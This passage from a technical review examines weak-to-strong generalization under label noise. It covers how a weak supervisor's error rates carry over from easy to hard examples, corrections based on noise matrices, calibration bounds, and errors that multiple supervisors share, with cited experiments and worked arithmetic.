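where A is the error that the student would have after training on true labels. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

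They also prove that weak labels alone can't always reveal which situation applies. In another example, two worlds have identical inputs and weak labels, but a student trained on one supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Only true labels can distinguish the two worlds. All their experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open how often accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice.

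### Learning hard patterns from mixed examples

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) contains the best argument for leaving inaccurate hard labels alone. It classifies examples by the patterns they contain. Both the weak and the strong model can use an *easy pattern*, but only the strong model can use a *hard pattern*. An example is easy-only, hard-only, or, if it contains both kinds of pattern, an *overlap* example.

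In the mathematicians' case, an arithmetic slip could be an easy pattern and a gap in a long argument a hard one. If a solution contains both, the supervisor notices the slip and correctly marks the solution as flawed. The strong model also detects the gap, and from many such solutions it can learn to associate gaps with the label "flawed". It can then identify solutions whose only flaw is a gap, without the developer having to correct the supervisor's unreliable labels for them.

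To test this, Shin and colleagues split each dataset in two. The weak model learned from true labels on one part and then labeled the other. The strong model trained only on that second part, using the weak model's labels. The researchers had to estimate which examples were overlaps, so they first classed examples as hard-only if the weak model had low confidence on them. They then classed as overlaps the remaining examples whose features most resembled the hard-only ones. From these groups they built training sets ranging from 0% to 100% overlap examples.

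The experiments used 19 language datasets, where a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and nine datasets where a combination of weak labeling sources supervised a small neural network. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples. On some datasets it approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels, while on others it stayed close to the supervisor's. Where overlap examples were scarce or hard to identify, the student could be less accurate than its supervisor. In a simulation that controlled the patterns directly, most of the improvement over the supervisor came on hard-only examples.

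However, their account assumes that the supervisor does no worse than chance on hard-only examples. Under that assumption, its labels on those examples are mostly noise and don't contradict what the student learns from the overlaps. A supervisor that misses most gaps does worse than chance on solutions whose only flaw is a gap, so the student learns from its labels that such solutions are sound.

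Suppose the supervisor flags 95% of the solutions with both a gap and a slip, but only 30% of those with just a gap. A student that treats all solutions with gaps alike will call them flawed if more than half have that label:

0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) > 0.5,

where p is the share that also contain a slip. This requires p to be above 31%. If the supervisor instead flagged half of the gap-only solutions, any share of overlaps would do. A student that also notices slips can fit the labels even better by learning that a gap matters only when there is a slip too, and then a large share of overlaps may not help.

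Shin and colleagues' account therefore also gives a reason to drop some hard examples. Removing the gap-only solutions would remove the misleading labels and leave the overlaps. Filtering by a trust score could do this if the score rated the labels on overlaps as reliable, but a filter that keeps only easy examples might discard the overlaps too.

### When a student repairs its teacher's errors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects its teacher, the weak supervisor, if two conditions hold. Both concern neighbors, which are similar examples such as a film review and its paraphrases. Wrongly labeled examples must have many correctly labeled neighbors of the same true class, and the student must usually give neighbors the same answer. Such a student can't copy a wrong label without also getting many correctly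 labeled neighbors wrong, which would raise its training error.

For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, their result has roughly this form within each class:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c).

Here α is the share of wrong weak labels in the class, which must be below one half, and c measures how widely the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. If c is 0.8, any large group containing a share p of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least a share 0.8p of the wrongly labeled ones. If c is above 2/3, the last term is negative, and a student that fits the weak labels closely must be more accurate than those labels. If c is 0, the formula doesn't guarantee that the student will correct any of the wrong labels.

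They tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which compared how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. The student was a linear classifier that used the output of a pretrained language model. On negative reviews, c was about 0.85. The teacher mislabeled 11% of these reviews and the student only 4%. On positive reviews, c was about 0.50, and the student was slightly worse than the teacher, with 35% wrong compared with 33%. (The student's figures are from the worst of five training runs.)

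Errors on hard examples can break the condition by clustering. A long proof from an unfamiliar area resembles other long proofs from that area, and the supervisor may have mislabeled most of those too. The wrong labels then have few correctly labeled neighbors, so c is small. If more than half of the labels in the cluster are wrong, a student that treats neighbors alike will also change its answer on the few correctly labeled solutions. An inaccurate relabeling model can create such clusters where the original errors were scattered.

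What counts as a neighbor depends on the student. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the "incredible" and "horrible" rule exactly, with no training error, and so correct none of the supervisor's mistakes. A stronger student may detect that two reviews have the same meaning, but it may also detect the features on which the supervisor fails.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

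More recent experiments train the weak supervisor on one kind of data and have it label another kind. This resembles the developer's problem when the supervisor learned from easy verified examples.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, first used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of photographs degraded in 19 ways, such as by blurring. The weak model learned from clear photographs and labeled the degraded ones for a strong model. On 11 of the 19 types of degradation, the strong model was less accurate than the weak model.

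They also used three datasets in which the source of the images changed. The table gives test accuracy, with an unchanged ImageNet experiment for comparison:

| Images | What changed | Weak model | Student | Strong model, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
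| Satellite images | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The students scored 12 points higher than their supervisor when there was no shift, but at most 3 points higher when there was one. On satellite images, the student did slightly worse than the supervisor, although the strong model could have reached almost 60% with true labels.

The loss was smaller in some text experiments. When weak models trained to judge helpfulness supervised a strong model on harmlessness, the strong model recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% without the shift. However, the shifted experiment had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden part of the loss.

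Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a shift in the mix of examples. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may rely on the background and fail on the minority of animals in unusual places. They prove for a regression problem that a student with enough weak labels always beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and the pool it labels. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited weak labels. Its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares.

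Hard examples are only loosely analogous to this minority, which differs in a misleading background feature and is not inherently harder. If they did behave like it, a supervisor trained on data with 5% hard examples would be a poor match for a pool with 50%. The squared difference between the two shares is 0.20, compared with 0.04 if 30% of the training data were hard.

Their experiments on image datasets supported the theory. They also found that they could remedy the failures by retraining the student only on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. This consistently improved results across ten teacher–student pairs. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss function without selecting examples and found no improvement, so the selection may have been important.

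### Leaving, correcting or dropping hard labels

The developer can leave the hard labels as they are, correct them with the error rates from easy examples, or drop the hard examples. The noise-matrix arithmetic from earlier shows that the second option can help, harm or make no difference. The table below assumes that errors are random within each class and that the student treats similar solutions alike. It shows what the student learns about hard solutions from three supervisors:

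| Misses, easy → hard | False alarms, easy → hard | Labels left alone | Labels corrected with easy rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 70% | 5% → 5% | Calls flawed solutions sound | Calls flawed solutions sound |
| 40% → 40% | 0.6% → 49% | Right on both classes | Calls sound solutions flawed |
| 30% → 60% | 5% → 10% | Calls flawed solutions sound | Right on both classes |

In the third row, the supervisor flags only 40% of the flawed hard solutions, so an uncorrected student labels them sound. Correcting with the easy rates lowers the threshold for "flawed" from 50% to 37.5%, just below 40%, so the student labels them flawed. This works only because the supervisor errs in the same direction on easy and hard solutions, and easy gold labels can't confirm that it does.

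If the developer drops the hard examples, the student doesn't learn the supervisor's mistakes on them, but it also learns nothing useful from the supervisor's labels for them. The student's accuracy then depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which was good in some of the experiments described earlier and poor in others.

Several experiments compare dropping examples with keeping them and leaving their labels unchanged. Jeon and colleagues trained students on the three shifted image datasets, with three weak models as supervisors. Average accuracy was 49.8% when the students trained on all the images and 50.1% when they trained only on images the weak models agreed on. Starting with the agreed images and then adding the rest gave 50.5%. The full method, which also learns how much weight to give each weak model, reached 52.0%. Dropping the disputed images therefore made almost no difference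 by itself, and the best methods used them later in training.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from dropping unreliable labels in one of their multiple-choice experiments. Their 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 73.8% without training and 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels. Training on filtered labels raised its score to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with true labels. The benefit was much smaller in the competition mathematics experiment described earlier, where the pool really was harder than the gold set.

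The film-review experiment gives indirect evidence that a model can learn to classify examples that were dropped from its training data. The student never trained on reviews that the word-counting rule couldn't label, but it misclassified only 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones. The 29% was lower than its 35% error rate on positive reviews that did have weak labels. The unlabeled reviews may have been easier, since a positive review that contains the word "horrible" is likely to be confusing.

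Results from He et al. support keeping hard examples, at least for written solutions. As the share of wrong final answers rose from 0% to 100%, the student's MATH accuracy varied by 4.6 points when it trained on full hard problems and by 9.4 points when it trained on easier subtasks. The best MATH result came from combining the two, with wrong answers in half of the hard solutions and a tenth of the subtask solutions. But as noted earlier, such results probably don't apply to one-word labels.

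Dropping examples also shrinks the training set, which can affect the student's performance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses linear regression and finds that the number of weakly labeled examples alone can determine whether the student does better or worse than its teacher. Depending on the noise, the student may do better in two separate ranges of that number and worse in between.

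Much less evidence exists on the remaining option, correcting hard labels with error rates estimated on easy examples. Hendrycks and colleagues used gold examples that were as hard as the pool, and Fiedler corrected totals but did not train a model on corrected labels. No experiment seems to have estimated a noise matrix from easy examples only, trained a strong model with it, and compared that model on hard examples with models trained on uncorrected or filtered labels. Even the comparisons between keeping and dropping hard labels mostly report accuracy on whole test sets, not on hard examples alone.

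## Checking and repairing the transfer to hard examples

Some examples in an easy gold set are harder than others, so the developer can check whether the error rates on the easiest ones predict the errors on the rest.

### Predicting the next difficulty bin

The test has three steps:

1. Sort the gold examples into bins by difficulty, using a measure that also exists for the pool.
2. Estimate the supervisor's error rate from the easier bins and use it to predict the rate in the next bin.
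3. Compare the prediction with the gold labels in that bin.

Suppose there are three bins of 333 gold solutions each, and the supervisor mislabels 10, 20 and 40 of them, or 3%, 6% and 12%. A flat estimate from the first two bins predicts 4.5% for the third, which is much too low. A straight line in *log-odds* does better. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of an error, which are the share of wrong labels divided by the share of right ones. The odds roughly double from the first bin to the second, from 0.031 to 0.064. Another such step gives odds of 0.132, or an error rate of 12%.

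The developer can then refit both estimates to all three bins and extend them to harder examples:

| Difficulty bin | Observed errors | Flat estimate | Line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| 4 | no gold labels | 7% | 22% |
| 5 | no gold labels | 7% | 38% |

Whether the developer should relabel bin 5 can depend on which estimate is right. A relabeling model that is wrong on 25% of the solutions in that bin would damage the labels if the flat estimate were right and improve them if the line were right. But the line's predictions are imprecise because the easiest bin contains only 10 errors. Even if the line is the right shape, the 95% intervals run from about 14% to 34% for bin 4 and from 20% to 60% for bin 5. A noise matrix would need separate lines for misses and false alarms, each fitted to even fewer errors.

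The Omni-MATH results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues allow a rough trial of this test. They give the share of wrong labels among those that their trust filter kept at each of five difficulty levels. The table applies both estimates to the three easiest levels and compares the predictions with the two hardest:

| Weak model | Flat estimate | Level 4–5: line | Level 4–5: actual | Level 5–6: line | Level 5–6: actual |
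|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24% | 56% | 81% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 47% | 55% | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 47% | 58% | 59% | 55% |

The line was much closer than the flat estimate in all six cases, though it was 25 points too low in one. The hard groups contained only 14 to 87 labels each. All the labels had passed a filter, so the trial provides little evidence about unfiltered weak labels.

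### What could bend the line

The line is itself an assumption. It follows from the Rasch model described earlier if the bins are equally spaced in difficulty, but bins with equal numbers of examples may not be. A Rasch curve with the 50% guessing floor fits the same three bins about as well but predicts 21% and 31% for the next two.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes another curve for how agents' success falls as tasks take humans longer. If each minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, success declines exponentially with task length. If a supervisor's errors followed this curve and solutions doubled in length from bin to bin, a 3% error rate in the first bin would grow to 6%, 11%, 22% and 39% in the next four. Data from three easy bins isn't enough to distinguish this curve from the straight line.

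Real error rates can also jump. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) models the log-odds of agents' success as a straight line in the logarithm of human working time, its measure of difficulty. The fit is fairly good, but success drops suddenly between a set of tasks that take under a minute and a set of longer ones. *How to game the METR plot* points to a sharper drop, which a curve fitted to the shorter tasks would hardly have predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four.

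The choice of examples in each bin may matter more than the shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable changes to the model mostly leave the estimates within their wide confidence intervals, while the selection of tasks has a very large effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) adds that comparing different tasks can't separate the effect of length from that of their other differences. In the mathematicians' case, the harder bins might also contain more geometry.

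A poor measure of difficulty could also hide the rise in errors. Answer length is easy to compute for an unlabeled pool, but Kordi and colleagues found that it correlated negatively with difficulty for language models on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (−0.28). Bins sorted by length could then show a flat or falling error rate even if the supervisor did much worse on hard questions.

The test needs no new labels, so there is little reason to skip it. If the prediction fails within the gold set, that is good evidence against applying a flat noise rate to harder examples. Success is weaker evidence for applying one, because the hard examples may be much harder than those in the last bin.

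### Noise matrices for neighborhoods of similar examples

The developer can try to estimate a separate noise matrix for each kind of example instead of extending a trend. However, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that matrices that vary by example are unidentifiable without further assumptions.

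Zhu and colleagues get the missing information from similar examples. They represent each example by a neural network's internal features, find its two nearest neighbors, and count how often the weak labels of all three agree. They do this separately within groups of similar examples to get local matrices.

The earlier worked example shows why agreement helps. The total of 15% marked "flawed" fitted both a 70% miss rate and a 5% one, but pairs of neighbors can tell these cases apart. If neighbors always have the same true label, the supervisor marks both as flawed in about 4% of pairs in the first case and 10% in the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that the frequencies of single labels, pairs and triples determine the matrix uniquely, as long as it is invertible and four conditions hold:

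- An example and its two nearest neighbors have the same true class.
- Given that class, the supervisor's errors on them are independent.
- All examples in the group have the same noise matrix.
- For each class, the correct label is the most likely one.

Hard examples can easily break these conditions. A proof with a subtle gap and its corrected version look almost identical but have different true labels. Nguyen and colleagues warn that neighbor-based methods struggle near the boundaries between classes. If the supervisor accepts every flawed solution that uses generating functions, neighboring labels agree perfectly, so the errors look like reliable labels.

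The 70% miss rate in the worked example violates the last condition. With two labels, it is enough that the supervisor marks flawed solutions as flawed more often than it marks sound ones as flawed. If the supervisor does worse than chance, however, the method swaps the two classes, and unlabeled data can't reveal the mistake, however much there is.

Zhu and colleagues tested local matrices on images with synthetic errors that depended on each image's features. They used 300 local matrices for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and five for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The table gives test accuracy:

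| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, one matrix | CIFAR-10, local matrices | CIFAR-100, one matrix | CIFAR-100, local matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 62.3% | 61.2% |
| 60% | 70.7% | 77.4% | 53.0% | 49.8% |

Local matrices helped on CIFAR-10, especially with many errors, but hurt on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues suggest that 10,000 images are too few to estimate a matrix with 10,000 entries. Noisy labels also made it harder to find neighbors with the same true class. Nearly every image had the same true class as its two nearest neighbors when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. With 40% wrong training labels, the share fell to 80% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100. The results are not broken down by difficulty, so they don't show whether the local matrices were right for the hardest images.

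Later methods rely on different assumptions. Cheng and colleagues assume that the more similar two examples are, the more similar their transition matrices are. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) first infers the most probable true class of some examples from the noisy data, then trains a network to predict how the supervisor labels each example given that class. That inference would presumably fail where most labels are wrong. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions, such as that the noise rate is limited or that the noise depends on parts of the example. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) shows that a causal version of the matrix is identifiable if the method can recover the part of the input that contributes to the noise.

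These methods use computing time rather than expert time. Where no hard gold labels exist, they can estimate how inconsistent the weak labels are among similar examples, but they can't establish whether a consistent label is correct unless one of their assumptions determines the answer.

### What a few hard gold labels buy

Even 30 gold labels, randomly chosen from the hard examples, can show that a noise rate is badly wrong. In bin 5 of the first example, the flat estimate predicts about two errors among 30 labels, and the line predicts about eleven. Collecting the 30 gold labels would take about 75 hours of expert time at the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators.

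A hundred hard gold labels could repair the noise matrix in the worked example. If 40 of the 100 solutions are flawed and the supervisor missed 28 of them, the estimated miss rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 84%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold for calling a solution flawed lies between 0.11 and 0.25, rather than at 0.50, as it did with the easy matrix. A hard solution that is certainly flawed has a 30% chance of a "flawed" mark, which is above this range, so the corrected classifier now labels it correctly. The repair still assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel any hard solution of the same class.

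Hard gold labels can also set the cut-off for a trust score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a procedure based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For a given cut-off, the upper bound on the share of wrong labels is

observed noise + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of gold-labeled examples whose scores pass the cut-off and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The developer uses the lowest cut-off whose bound stays below a target. At 95% confidence, the second term adds about 12 percentage points with 100 selected labels and 4 points with 1,000. If only one example in six passes the cut-off, 100 selected labels require 600 hard gold labels, or about 1,500 hours at the same pace.

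Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this in chess with 3,000 gold labels, a target of 10% noise and a confidence level of 90%. The procedure kept 16.1% of the pool, and less than 10% of the kept labels were wrong. However, the formula is valid only for a cut-off fixed in advance, and the procedure had chosen its cut-off from 3,000 candidates. When they corrected for that choice, the lowest possible bound on the noise was 15.1%, so no cut-off met the target. They suggest testing only about 100 candidates, or choosing the cut-off on one part of the gold labels and checking it on another. By the same formula, the bound would still have been above 12% with 100 candidates.

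An exact binomial bound would use the expert labels more efficiently than Hoeffding's inequality. If 5 of 100 selected labels are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 17% on the error rate at 95% confidence, while the exact binomial bound gives about 10%.

Whichever formula is used, the main condition is that the calibration labels come from the target distribution, so a bound from easy gold examples doesn't apply to hard ones. The chess test met this condition, so it didn't test transfer across difficulty levels. The bound also covers only the average over all selected labels, which can look good even when most of the hard ones are wrong, as in the Omni-MATH experiment. To rely on labels for hard examples, the developer needs a separate bound for them.

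### Using the strong model's own labels

Where the weak labels are unreliable, the strong model might do better training on its own answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a selector to estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. If that probability is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own label. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

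They trained the selector on ARC, the school science questions, by comparing the strong model's answers with the true ones. The method therefore needs gold labels, but not for the target questions. With models of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters as the weak and strong models, it gave these accuracies:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
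| Weak labels, plus ARC training without selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| True labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The second row is a control in which the strong model trained on the ARC gold labels but never replaced a weak label with its own. On SciQ and BoolQ, this control achieved at least two thirds of the full method's improvement, so much of the benefit there seems to come from the extra training on true labels rather than from choosing between labels.

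Lang, Huang and Li also tested the selector on two sets of questions that the strong model finds much harder, Winogrande (commonsense puzzles about what a word refers to) and GSM8K. The table compares its AUC with that of a selector trained on the same dataset as the test questions:

| Test questions | Selector trained on the same dataset | Selector trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
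| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.48 |

They describe this as decent generalization across tasks and difficulties, but on GSM8K the ARC selector was slightly worse than chance, so it would have replaced weak labels more or less at random. GSM8K differs from ARC in both subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the failure. They trained no students on the two harder datasets, so the full method is untested there.

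One can also do without the selector. Canavan and colleagues mention an algorithm called ICM, which searches for labels that are consistent according to the model and that help predict one another. Training on these labels matched training on gold labels when the training sets were small. But consistency alone can't reveal an error that the model makes throughout a group of hard examples.

### Agreement between supervisors as a warning

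A second supervisor provides another check. When two supervisors give different answers to a two-way question, one of them must be wrong, so the developer can send those examples to an expert or leave them out. This check needs no gold labels for the hard examples, and its main expense is running the second supervisor. Both supervisors may make the same mistake, though, and the check would miss it.

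Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two supervisors miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of flaws that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each supervisor misses 5% of flaws in easy solutions and 70% in hard ones, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3 in each case. Both then miss the same 1.7% of easy flaws and the same 55% of hard ones. Disagreement exposes about two thirds of each supervisor's misses on easy solutions but only about a fifth on hard ones. If 40% of the solutions are flawed and each supervisor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a "sound" verdict from both is wrong 1% of the time on easy solutions and 29% of the time on hard ones. A developer who tested agreement on the easy gold set would find it almost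 perfectly reliable.

This happens even though the correlation is the same for easy and hard solutions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors are only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the higher error rate may weaken the check more than any change in correlation does. It also found that errors become more alike as models get more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between accurate models as well, and between models from the same developer.

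Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors among 15 open models, using probes on the models' activations to judge the same claims from five datasets. When the more accurate of two models' probes accepted a false claim, the other probe disagreed only about 40% of the time. Choosing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, this share was slightly higher for models from different families.

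Supervisors of different kinds may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli's panel of nine judges did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge.

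Filtering training data by agreement between weak models has had mixed results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only questions on which two weak models agreed in their multiple-choice experiments. Compared with random weak labels, this improved five of eight students by up to 2 points and made the three largest Qwen students about 1 point worse. They did not try this filter on the harder mathematics problems.

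Gorbett and colleagues also propose detecting some shared errors without gold labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The share of false claims that both models accept is at least as high as the share of pairs where this happens.

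A developer could run this check directly on hard examples, as long as each one has a clear opposite. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. These figures adjust for the models' tendency to answer "yes". The check missed cases in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Models trained to answer consistently mostly make this kind of error, so a low rate of contradictions is no evidence that their shared labels are correct.
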